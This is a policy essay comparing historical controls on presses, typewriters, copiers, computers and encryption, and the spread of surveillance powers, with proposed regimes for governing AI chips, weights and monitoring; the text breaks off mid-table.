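Governments tried to control general-purpose information tools long before computers existed. A printing press, typewriter or photocopier can produce sermons, invoices or calls for revolution, and nobody can tell which by looking at the machine. England under Charles II, communist Romania and the Soviet Union restricted who could own or use such machines, hoping to control what people wrote and read.

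### England's twenty printers

Charles II came to the throne in 1660, after a civil war and eleven years of republican rule. His secretary of state told the House of Commons that "the exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had helped cause the rebellion (Deazley, *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, 2008). Parliament responded with the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, whose preamble calls for "reducing and limiting the number of Printing Presses".

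The Act let the number of master printers fall to 20 through deaths and retirements, not counting the king's printers and those of the two universities. Only four founders could cast metal type. The Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London would fill any vacancies. Most masters could keep two presses, and those who had held high office in their guild could keep three, so the 20 would have had between 40 and 60 presses. Each master had to post a £300 bond, about ten years' wages for a craftsman, as security that he would print only licensed books.

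Every book also needed a licence. Judges approved law books, the secretaries of state approved history and politics, and the bishops or universities approved nearly everything else. The licence and the printer's name had to appear at the front of the book, and the licenser kept a copy of the manuscript so that nobody could alter the text afterwards.

To find secret presses, the Act required carpenters who built presses, smiths who forged their ironwork and landlords who let rooms for printing to notify the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers and booksellers. Anyone who failed to do so forfeited £5, half of which went to whoever brought the case. The Company's officers and the king's messengers could take a constable and search any shop where they suspected illegal printing, but they needed a special warrant to search the house of a nobleman or of anyone outside the book trade.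 Printers who broke the law were barred from the trade for three years for a first offence and for life for a second.

The drafters also blamed unemployed printers for much of the "secret Printing in corners". A master who had no journeyman (a trained printer working for wages) had to hire one who asked for work, even if he didn't need him. A journeyman who turned down a job could go to prison for at least three months.

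#### What the Act stopped

The limit of 20 never took full effect, because London always had more printing houses than that. Searches did catch some people. In 1663 Roger L'Estrange, the government's new Surveyor of the Press, raided the printer John Twyn at night and found him printing a book that justified rebellion. A court convicted Twyn of treason, a much older crime than unlicensed printing, and he was executed in 1664.

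Newspapers give the best evidence that licensing had an effect. While the Licensing Act was in force, the official *London Gazette* had very little competition. Unlicensed newspapers appeared within months of the Act lapsing in 1679, and several more began soon after it lapsed for good in 1695. A political crisis also increased demand for news in 1679, but newspapers were easier to police than pamphlets. A newspaper has to come out on time and tell its readers where to buy it, which makes its printer easy to find. The printer of a single pamphlet could work at night, put a false name and city on the title page, or have the job done in the Netherlands.

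The Stationers' Company was an unreliable enforcer. The Act protected its members' exclusive rights to print particular books, so they had much more reason to hunt for pirated copies than for seditious pamphlets, which sold well and which some members printed themselves. L'Estrange distrusted the Company throughout his 25 years as Surveyor. Deazley describes how responsibility for suppressing unlicensed books moved from the Company to L'Estrange and the king's messengers.

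The Company's privileges also helped end the Act. The philosopher John Locke complained to his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament, that the Stationers' monopoly on classical authors produced badly printed books at "excessive rates". In 1695 Clarke gave the House of Lords the Commons' reasons for dropping the Act. The Commons said the Act had "in no wise answered the end for which it was made" and that the courts could punish seditious writers anyway. Most of their other reasons concerned trade. The government went on prosecuting authors and printers after publication, but it never restored the licensing system.

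### Romania's typewriters

A decree that took effect on 28 April 1983 required Romanians to register their typewriters with the police. The decree's stated purpose was to stop people from typing anti-communist leaflets, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. Copying machines also came under new restrictions, as a heading in Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983) shows.

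The CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950), an intelligence report that the agency had not evaluated, describes an earlier Romanian order to register typewriters and duplicators with the militia (the police). The report predicted that the authorities would confiscate machines from people they did not trust. The regime issued a new decree 33 years later, which suggests that the first had lapsed or had not worked well.

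Registration could help the police trace a leaflet because typewriter letters wear and shift differently on each machine. Police could keep a typed sample from every registered machine and compare it with any leaflet they found. The Eighth Hungarian Tribe (1983), an émigré magazine strongly hostile to the regime, wrote that the police "fingerprinted" each typewriter. Owners had to bring their machines back every year for officers to inspect the keys, according to an article that the sociologist Pavel Câmpeanu smuggled out in the 1980s, now in the online archive of RRCHNM, an American history centre. Comparing a leaflet with every sample by eye would have been slow, so the samples were probably most useful when the police already had a suspect.

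Underground publishing was weaker in Romania than in other communist countries. Radio Romania International's *The underground press in communist Romania* attributes this to the Securitate, the most repressive political police in the region, and treats typewriter registration as one of its methods, so it is hard to say how much the decree achieved by itself. The Securitate had at least one agent in every factory, school and large shop, according to RCI USA's *The History of Romania in One Object* (2020), written by two historians for the Romanian Cultural Institute. The historians add that the police quickly found most people who scattered leaflets or wrote slogans on walls, and that courts sentenced them to many years in prison.

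The historians focus on Valentin Hurduc, whom the Securitate never caught. He worked in the shop that printed the Communist Party's newspaper, which the state must have considered one of the most secure workplaces in the country. He smuggled out parts and built a small press at home. Between 1988 and 1989 he scattered 20,000 leaflets in central Bucharest, and he also produced an underground paper. The typewriter file was no use against him because he had not used a typewriter.

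The decree also affected people who had no interest in leaflets. Typewriters were not sold in shops, and owners had to explain to the police every year why they needed one, according to the Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014). A student or a novelist could avoid this by writing by hand. Nobody can measure how many letters, essays and stories people decided not to type, because the police would have had no record of them. The system ended when Romanians overthrew the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu in the revolution of December 1989.

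### Soviet copiers and samizdat

The Soviet Union let people buy typewriters but kept photocopiers away from the public. The physicist Vladimir Fridkin built one of the country's first in Moscow in 1953, and his colleagues used it to copy scientific articles. A few years later the KGB, the Soviet security service, had the machine destroyed in case someone copied forbidden material on it. Institutes and offices that later acquired copiers kept them in locked rooms. Staff needed permission for each job, and an operator logged every one.

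These rules slowed copying but didn't stop it. Readers of *samizdat*, Russian for "self-published", typed out banned books with carbon paper between the sheets. A typist who takes ten minutes a page needs 50 hours for a 300-page book, and might get five readable copies. A copier that does ten pages a minute could make the same five copies in two and a half hours. But readers could type another batch from each copy. If every reader typed five more, the sixth round would produce 15,625 copies. Real chains grew much more slowly, since few readers had the time or the nerve. Some people also photographed the pages, or persuaded copier operators to make copies without logging them.

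The *Chronicle of Current Events*, a typed bulletin on human-rights abuses, ran to more than 60 issues between 1968 and the early 1980s. Locking up copiers had not been enough to stop it, but the KGB halted it for about a year and a half from late 1972 by arresting people close to the bulletin and threatening to arrest more whenever a new issue appeared. Foreign radio stations also read samizdat texts on the air, so a single typescript that got to the West could reach a large audience in the Soviet Union.

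Alexander Solzhenitsyn's history of the Soviet prison camps, *The Gulag Archipelago*, spread this way. In 1973 the KGB interrogated one of his typists and seized a hidden copy. Solzhenitsyn had already sent another copy abroad, and he now told his publishers to publish it. The book came out in Paris that December.

The state punished only a small minority of the people it suspected. A 1975 KGB report counted about 350 people prosecuted for anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda between 1971 and 1974, and about 63,000 called in for a warning. The warnings covered many kinds of behaviour besides samizdat, but they show how much the system relied on fear. A warning took the KGB an afternoon, and it made the person's friends and colleagues more careful too.

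The Soviet leadership lifted the controls itself. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the authorities began to allow open criticism, and in 1989 a leading Moscow literary magazine printed parts of *The Gulag Archipelago*. The Interior Ministry dropped its restrictions on copiers that year, and a press law abolished censorship in 1990.

### How well do these cases fit AI?

AI chips are much easier to control than printing presses. A carpenter and a smith could make a press in the 1660s, and Hurduc made one at home in the 1980s, but no hobbyist can make an H100. A chip register could therefore be more complete than any list of presses or typewriters, and it would be quite useful against large training runs. It would be less useful against stolen or published models, because copying weights takes much less effort than retyping a novel.

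The Stationers' Company illustrates the risk of leaving enforcement to an industry. A cloud company will look for customers who pay with stolen cards without being told to, because they lose it money, but a customer who secretly trains a forbidden model may be one of its best clients. The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers would have a similar conflict of interest, because the developers they check would hire them. England responded by giving more of the work to an official with his own powers of search. The European Commission's AI Office is a modern equivalent, though it still depends heavily on what companies tell it.

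The effect on lawful use depends mainly on who has to ask for permission. A rule for a dozen frontier developers would deter few other people. The Romanian decree affected everyone who wanted to type, and identity checks on AI users could come closer to that. OpenAI's vetting asks security professionals why they need access, much as the militia asked people why they needed a typewriter. The consequences are far milder, because a company can only refuse service. But people with an embarrassing medical question or an unpopular political project might still prefer not to explain themselves, and a regulator would never hear from them.

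The three states were suppressing speech, often speech that many citizens agreed with, so printers, typists and copier operators were willing to take risks to help spread it. Far fewer people would help someone make a pathogen, and more would probably report it. A regime against dangerous AI should therefore be easier to enforce than censorship, at least where people agree about the danger. They may not agree about a ban on AI research, because many scientists would consider that research legitimate work.

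AI is harder to control because more is at stake. Charles II could tolerate a few hundred seditious pamphlets, and the Soviet Union survived for 18 years after *The Gulag Archipelago* appeared in Paris. Censors could call their work a success if most people never saw a banned text. Later controls on computers and encryption also had military aims, but they too could be useful without stopping everything. In the earlier example of a million people with a dangerous capability, a regime would have to block 99.99% of attempts. None of these three states came close to that rate against banned writing, even though Romania had informers in every workplace and the Soviet Union could send people to labour camps for what they typed.

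## What happened to state controls on computers and encryption?

The United States restricted exports of computers and encryption to protect its military lead and its ability to spy on other countries. These controls are a closer precedent for AI than the rules on presses and typewriters, because officials were not trying to suppress opinions. They also show what can happen to limits on a technology that keeps getting cheaper.

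### Limits on computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes today's restrictions on AI chips as the latest use of the same strategy.

The state of Soviet electronics is the best evidence that CoCom achieved something. By the mid-1980s the Soviet industry was at least seven years behind the West despite heavy spending and spying, according to estimates cited by Asia Times. China faced milder restrictions and got nearly all the equipment it wanted. But Soviet planners had also decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers, which would have kept them behind IBM under any export rules. Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that changes in Western controls during the 1960s changed Soviet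 technology policy. That suggests the controls mattered, but it doesn't show how much of the gap they caused.

CoCom closed in 1994, and a looser, voluntary forum called the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. American exporters still needed a licence to sell a computer above a certain speed to countries such as China, Russia and India. The rules measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the main changes to the limit.

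| Date announced | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1993 | About 200 MTOPS |
| In force until January 1996 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Presidents revised the speed limits on computer exports seven times in eight years and raised them almost a thousandfold, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. That is about 2.4-fold a year. A single H100 chip today is more than a hundred times as fast as the 2002 limit.

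Officials raised the limits mainly because ordinary machines kept reaching them. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000.

Buyers could also link cheap machines into a cluster. GAO's earlier report *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, from readily available parts. In theory, 20 of the fastest mass-market processors of that summer would have been enough. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective. However, officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that clusters were harder to run than to build, and the Defense Department concluded in 2001 that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer.

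American companies argued that foreign rivals would take any sales they lost, but the evidence for this was weak. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market, and that Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. In December 2001 the White House told Congress that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available early the next year, and named ten companies as makers. Officials had relied on what the industry told them, and when GAO contacted the ten companies, only one was making such a server. After the United States raised its limit in January 2002, other Wassenaar members still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, so American companies could sell much faster machines without a licence than their competitors could.

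The government based the limits more on the market than on the danger. Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen 190,000 MTOPS based on what was on sale and what they thought the government could control. Yet in 2001 the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads had reported that 10,000 MTOPS, one-nineteenth of the new limit, would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers.

Nobody measured what the controls delayed, partly because the US government did not systematically gather information on how other countries used the computers. A 1998 Energy Department study, which GAO summarises, found that personal computers were adequate for designing a simple first bomb, so the controls could not have stopped a new nuclear state from designing one. Faster machines would have helped China's programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, so the controls may have slowed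 improvements to Chinese warheads.

Enforcement was also patchy. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million during an investigation into computers that had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The Chinese government decided when American officials could visit, and more than 700 checks on computers exported to China were outstanding in January 2002. A completed check confirmed only where a machine was, not what its owner did with it.

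### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law put it on the same list as rocket launchers, and until 1983 every encryption export needed its own licence from the State Department. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the export controls as a way to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read fewer messages.

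A key is a number, and each extra bit in its length doubles how many keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1992 the government agreed to approve software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. A personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000). At the same speed, a 56-bit key would have taken more than 5,000 years.

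These rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to pay for two versions of each product, so customers at home often got the weak version too. Diffie and Landau call export control "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption in both markets. They worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that wanted looser rules, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the policy's success. In 2000 they wrote that encryption still protected a minuscule share of the world's communications, which they blamed on technical difficulty and weak demand as well as export controls.

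The government had much less success with individual programmers. Philip Zimmermann wrote a free email program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies spread abroad over the internet, and a federal grand jury investigated him for more than a year before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not challenge the book, although the rules covered the same code on a floppy disk.

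#### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device for encrypting telephone calls, which worried officials who relied on wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative called Clipper, a chip with strong 80-bit encryption that police could bypass. The White House presented it as a voluntary programme on 16 April 1993 (USACM 1994). AT&T agreed to put Clipper in its device, and the government promised to buy many of the devices at over $1,000 each.

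With every call, the chip sent an extra block of data that contained the call's key in encrypted form. Two government agencies each held half of what was needed to decrypt it. Police with permission for a wiretap would record the call, read the chip's serial number and ask both agencies for their halves.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, discovered that the receiving chip's check on the extra block was too weak. A user could send a fake block that passed the check but was useless to the police, and still get the strong encryption. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the NSA had given him a sample device and let him publish what he found. NIST (1994), the government's standards agency, replied that the technology still met its basic objective and that nobody had to use it.

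The Clipper chip's bigger weakness may have been that it was voluntary, since criminals had no reason to choose a system that the police could open. Few other customers wanted it either, and AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it.

#### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he did, and at first it wanted a licence even for his academic paper about the method. Bernstein sued in 1995, and a district judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech. In May 1999 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional "prior restraint", meaning they required people to get permission before speaking.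 The rules let officials refuse on vague grounds, set no deadline for applications referred to the president, and did not allow courts to review the final decision.

This victory did not last as a precedent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 the district judge ruled that he lacked standing to challenge them.

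#### The end of the limits, and what they left behind

President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the more lenient Commerce Department in December 1996. The same year, a two-year study for Congress concluded that the controls were damaging American industry and should be relaxed quickly, as Tech Monitor reported. The decisive change came in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* allowed exports with keys of any length to nongovernment customers, usually after a technical review. Programmers could put freely available source code online if they told the bureau where to find it. Bans on sales to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained.

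Bernstein's case probably added to the pressure, since the White House announced the new policy four months after he won on appeal. But Diffie and Landau describe the change mainly as a victory for the computer industry after a long struggle.

The weak encryption outlived the rules that had required it. Programmers in the 1990s had built "export-grade" options into the software that secures websites, and many sites still accepted them in 2015. Researchers found that someone who controlled the connection between a browser and a site could trick both into using a 512-bit key of a type the old rules had allowed. (Keys of this type are longer because an attacker can break them without trying every number.)

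Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that more than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable to one such attack. LWN reported that the NSA's website was vulnerable too. Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described a related attack that worked against 8.4% of the million most popular domains. The policy had helped American spies in the 1990s, but 15 years after it ended, it still exposed people who had never heard of it to attacks.

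### Would controls on AI face the same pressures?

The table compares the main reasons that the older controls weakened with the position of AI today. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Pressure | Computers | Encryption | AI chips | Weights and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cost | Strong | Strong | Strong, because training needs fewer chips each year | Strong |
| Foreign suppliers | Weak | Moderate | Moderate, and growing in China | Strong, since China publishes leading open-weight models |
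| Free copying | None | Strong | None | Strong |
| Commercial opposition | Strong | Strong | Strong | Mixed |
| Courts | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Strong for papers and code, probably weaker for weights |

Limits on AI chips are harder to get around by combining ordinary hardware than limits on the computers of the 1990s were. In 2000, twenty ordinary processors could together exceed the export limit, whereas matching even the theoretical performance of 29,000 H100s would take about 145,000 gaming cards. Control is also easier because few companies make AI chips, large clusters are conspicuous because of their power use, and the newest export rule counts linked data centres together.

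Officials had to raise the old MTOPS limits repeatedly to avoid controlling ordinary products, and an organised industry was always ready to ask for further increases. A limit on AI training would have to be lowered as algorithms improve. Regulators (or Congress, under the FRONTIER Act) would therefore be extending it to more companies every few years against the same kind of opposition. They should at least check the industry's forecasts themselves, as GAO did in 2002 by contacting ten manufacturers.

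Model weights are more like PGP. A home connection of 100 megabits a second can download 140 gigabytes of weights in about three hours, though nobody will publish them as a book, because they would fill tens of millions of printed pages. Once weights are public, an export rule would be no more effective than it was against PGP. Before then, commercial interests may help keep them contained. Software companies in the 1990s needed to sell copies of their encryption abroad, while companies with closed AI models sell access and already want to keep the weights secret. Developers of open-weight models, however, want to distribute theirs.

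Algorithms resemble encryption most closely, because a short paper or program can contain the whole idea. A rule requiring AI researchers to get permission before publishing would face the First Amendment objection that Bernstein raised. Congress could meet some of the appeals court's complaints by setting clear criteria, deadlines and a right to judicial review, but a judge might still reject the restriction itself. A ban on publishing weights would probably be easier to defend, because the court's reasoning relied on the fact that people read source code to understand ideas, and nobody can read billions of numbers that way.

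Clipper is the closest precedent for AI chips that need permission to run. One researcher with a sample device found its flaw about a year after the announcement, when few people had bought one. A similar flaw in millions of AI chips would be far more expensive to fix, so their designers should let hostile experts test them before mass production. A remote shutdown feature could also stay in the hardware after a government repealed the law requiring it, just as export-grade encryption stayed in web software. Hackers who later found a way to trigger it could turn off other people's data centres.

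## Do monitoring systems spread beyond their first purpose?

Export-grade encryption outlived its purpose because nobody removed it. A monitoring system can also last, and grow, because people find new uses for it. Critics call this function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system is properly meant to do. That is, each extension looks small, but together they change what the system is for before anyone has debated the change. A new use may still prove justified after that debate.

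Monitoring systems can spread in several ways. Someone may put existing data to a new use. American courts, for example, create criminal records to process cases, but companies also sell them as background checks. *Criminal Data Function Creep* examined the records of 104 New Jersey residents and found that some of the information was wrong or misleading. Another organisation may get access to the data, as when the police obtain health records. Legislators may add to the list of offences that justify a search. Or somebody may link several systems, so a search that used to cover one town covers the whole country.

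### Why another search is so cheap

A monitoring system is expensive to build, but each additional search costs very little. Nobody would spend $50 million on a database to catch people who let their dogs foul the pavement. Once the database exists, though, a search for them might cost only $5 of an official's time, which may seem worthwhile.

The official also doesn't bear the harm a search does to other people. Suppose a search brings the agency a benefit *b*, costs it *c*, and does harm *h* to the people it exposes. The agency has a reason to search whenever *b* > *c*, but the search is worthwhile overall only if *b* > *c* + *h*. If *b* is $20, *c* is $5 and *h* is $100, the agency gains $15, but everyone together, including the agency, loses $85. The people harmed never agreed to it, and if the search is secret, they can't complain.

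Officials also risk more blame for leaving data unused than for searching it needlessly. A detective who ignores a database that might have identified a murderer will have to explain why, while an unnecessary search is seldom discovered.

Data about people's movements and habits are useful for many purposes. *The irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (Carrigan, 2015) quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic as saying that the same statistical tools can find bad credit risks, customers about to change phone company, and terrorists. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, treats function creep as normal for algorithmic systems. That seems too strong as a general rule, since some instruments can measure only one thing, but it is a fair warning about large databases of personal information.

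### What the official counts show

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001. One section lets judges issue delayed-notice warrants, which allow police to search a home in secret and tell the occupant weeks later. Attorney General John Ashcroft presented the legislation as a way to stop terrorists before they struck. But the section applied to every federal crime, and Representative Jerrold Nadler, whose district included the World Trade Center site, asked what that had to do with terrorism.

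Delayed-notice search warrants have been used very little for terrorism cases. *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014) reports that terrorism accounted for at most 1.4% of them in any year from 2006 to 2011, while drug cases accounted for about three-quarters over the whole period. In 2013, terrorism accounted for 51 of 11,129 requests, or 0.5% (Common Dreams, 2014). The U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* gives no figure for terrorism, but drug cases made up 72% of that year's 16,987 requests, followed by fraud at 6% and weapons at 5%. Judges denied 73 of those requests, or about one in 230.

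The number of warrants rose from about 25 in 2002 to 5,601 in 2012, then roughly tripled by 2023. The count probably includes warrants for tracking phones and cars and for reading email, so Witmer-Rich warns that the rise may not reflect a boom in secret house searches. Police had often done this tracking and reading without a warrant, so some of the increase may mean that judges were checking more of what the police did.

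The statute allowed delayed-notice warrants in drug cases from the start, so using them there did not expand their legal scope. But officials had promoted this general power by talking about a narrow danger. A law on AI monitoring could have the same defect if its sponsors talk about pandemics while its text allows any lawful use.

#### British councils

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) set rules for covert surveillance by public bodies, including local councils. A UK government review said in January 2011 that counterterrorism was only one of the act's purposes and that councils had no role in it, although people often call RIPA an anti-terrorism law. Councils mostly used the act to investigate benefit fraud, environmental crime and dishonest traders. They drew criticism for secretly watching people to find out whose dog was fouling the pavement or whether a child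 lived in a school's catchment area.

The Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* (2009) counted 9,894 authorisations in 2008–09 for "directed surveillance", or covertly watching someone in public, by public bodies outside law enforcement. For councils alone, the best count comes from freedom-of-information requests by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Local Government Lawyer's *Big Brother Watch demands greater transparency on use of RIPA powers* reports that the group found 9,607 cases at 345 councils over three years, or about 3,200 a year, and that 26 councils had spied on dog owners.

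Parliament tightened the rules in 2012. Councils now need a magistrate's approval, and they can use directed surveillance only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, or for sales of alcohol or tobacco to children. By 2017 they were making about 310 authorisations a year, according to the *Annual Report 2017* of IPCO, the office that now oversees these powers. This was about 90% below the earlier figure. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* shows similar numbers for the next two years.

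The new rules do not explain the whole fall in council authorisations. Authorisations by law enforcement agencies, which did not have to meet the new conditions, fell by 63% between 2008–09 and 2017. If council authorisations had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about 1,200 in 2017 instead of 310, and the new rules might explain that difference. IPCO also mentions budget cuts and closer work with the police. The commissioner worried that some authorities might soon use the power too little.

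#### The FBI and foreign intelligence

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, estimates that the program had about 350,000 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of the targets, but it can search those data for an American's name, phone number or email address. Before 2024, it could run such searches solely to find evidence of an ordinary crime.

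Newsday reports that the FBI ran nearly 120,000 searches about Americans in 2022 and that analysts had repeatedly made improper ones. The number fell to 57,094 in the year to November 2023 and 5,518 the following year, then rose to 7,413 in the year to November 2025. ODNI attributes the drop to tighter technical controls, new policies and more cautious staff. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports that 98.9% of the searches the Justice Department reviewed complied with the rules. At that rate, about 80 of the 7,413 searches would have broken them.

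In April 2024 Congress banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime, but the same law widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international drug trade. The law therefore restricted one form of function creep and allowed another, though Congress passed it in public and a special court reviewed the government's plan for collecting information on the drug trade. The court rejected the first plan in February 2025 because its rules for handling Americans' data were too loose, and approved an amended one in April.

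### Contact tracing and licence plates

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Phones and small tokens exchanged signals by Bluetooth, and the government said it would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, after more than three-quarters of residents had joined, a minister told Parliament that the police could demand the data under the ordinary Criminal Procedure Code. The police had already done so in a murder investigation.

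The minister in charge of the app admitted that he had overlooked the Code when he made the earlier promise. After a public outcry, Parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data could face two years in prison. The law still permitted a use that the government had originally ruled out. Singapore shut the system down in 2023 and deleted the data, except for records connected with the murder case.

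The mistake is easy to repeat. Anthropic can promise to use passport scans only to verify its customers, but a privacy policy can't override a general police power. Only legislation can do that, and Singapore passed its law after the data existed.

American licence-plate readers spread to new uses through links between local systems. Many towns bought roadside cameras from the company Flock Safety to find stolen cars and investigate violent crime. The cameras log each passing vehicle, and police departments can let other departments around the country search their records. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported more than 4,000 searches that state and local police had made for federal agents or for immigration-related reasons. Many of the towns whose cameras supplied the data had not agreed to help with immigration enforcement.

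There is no official national count of immigration searches. The reported figure comes from search logs in which officers type their own reasons, so it leaves out any immigration search labelled "investigation". In August 2025 Flock acknowledged pilot programmes with federal immigration agencies and paused them. An Illinois audit found that border officials had gained access to the state's data despite a law against using it for immigration enforcement. By early 2026 several cities, including Evanston in Illinois and Santa Cruz in California, had decided to end their contracts. Ending a contract protects a city's drivers from then on, but the city can't take back the results of earlier searches.

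### Which systems have stayed narrow?

The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for more than 60 years, and it still uses its safeguards mainly to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its standard agreement from the early 1970s requires it to request only the minimum information it needs and to protect commercial secrets. States can object to individual inspectors. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the agency's members drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors much wider access for the same purpose. Each state could decide whether to accept it.

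When chemical weapons inspectors analyse a sample at a factory, they can run their equipment in a "blinded" mode that compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and hides everything else. A company can then show that it is not making nerve gas while keeping the recipe for its new pesticide secret.

These regimes are harder to extend to new purposes than a police database. The monitored governments have lawyers, diplomats and the power to refuse, and they must consent to every extension. A measurement of enriched uranium is also of little use to a tax inspector or an immigration officer, who might both want a record of someone's movements.

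Inspections of states can still be misused. In the 1990s the UN Special Commission searched Iraq for banned weapons, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. The scandal helped to discredit the commission, which the Security Council replaced that December. This may have happened partly because Iraq had lost a war and could not easily refuse inspectors. If the United States and China signed a treaty as equals, each would have more power to object than Iraq had, but also a stronger motive to spy.

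Wiretaps are an intermediate case. Since 1968, Congress has added many crimes to the list that can justify a wiretap, yet federal and state authorities reported only 1,735 in 2025, 24% fewer than the year before, according to U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Investigators must persuade a judge that ordinary methods have failed or would be unlikely to work, and someone usually has to listen to the calls. Witmer-Rich notes that a federal appeals court had required a similar showing of necessity for delayed-notice searches, but Congress chose a looser standard. The two totals measure different things, but they fit the idea that a power spreads less when each use takes effort.

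The evidence above shows how monitoring systems spread and that the danger is real, but it doesn't show how often they spread, so it can't support a claim that spread is inevitable. Journalists and scholars write about the systems that spread, and Congress orders statistics on powers that are already controversial. A database that does one routine job for 30 years gets neither kind of attention. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to list systems when they start, including the routine ones, and follow them for decades.

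### What else could AI monitoring data be used for?

The table applies these lessons to each level of control. The other uses are possibilities, and most of the monitoring systems do not yet exist.

| Level | Data held | What else they could serve | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensing developers | Safety tests, security plans, planned models | Helping a favoured rival; planning a theft of weights | Separate custody, with criminal penalties for leaks |
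| 2. Compute reporting | Names of large customers; size and timing of their jobs | Commercial spying; tax or immigration cases; pressure on unpopular customers | Not collecting data on small customers; early deletion |
| 3. Chip tracking | Owners and locations of chips | Tax collection; seizure of assets; choosing military targets | Yes-or-no outputs, such as "outside the forbidden countries" |
| 4. Data-centre inspection | Logs, code and sensor readings, possibly users' prompts | Industrial espionage; searches for evidence against users | Yes-or-no outputs, with raw data staying on site |
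| 5. Monitoring individuals | Researchers' contacts and work; identity documents; conversations | Ordinary policing; immigration enforcement; finding dissidents | Not collecting; early deletion of anything not flagged |

Collecting less information is hardest to use as a safeguard at level 1, because officials must read a security plan to judge it. At level 3, a landmark server can time a chip's reply, record that the chip passed, and discard the measurement. An enforcement agency would still need owners' names for its register, but not a continuous record of every chip's location.

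The classifiers that companies might use to look for forbidden AI research are especially easy to repurpose. The expensive part is sending every conversation through a monitoring system. Once that works, an engineer could make it look for protest plans by changing the instructions or a few thousand training examples. Officials might still receive only a "yes" or "no", so limiting the output in this way is a poor safeguard unless somebody also controls what the classifier looks for.

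An international regime could give both sides a veto over the list of questions, and have the device run only software that both have signed. A domestic regime could publish the list, have a court approve changes to it, and let outside auditors test the classifier with harmless political conversations. These checks would work less well if the government kept the list secret to stop people from evading it.

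### Could a later government undo the safeguards?

A safeguard that depends on the good intentions of the government that introduced it may fail when another takes office. The ratings below are rough and assume a later government that wants the data and can pass laws.

| Safeguard | How a later government could undo it | Are past data safe? | Durability |
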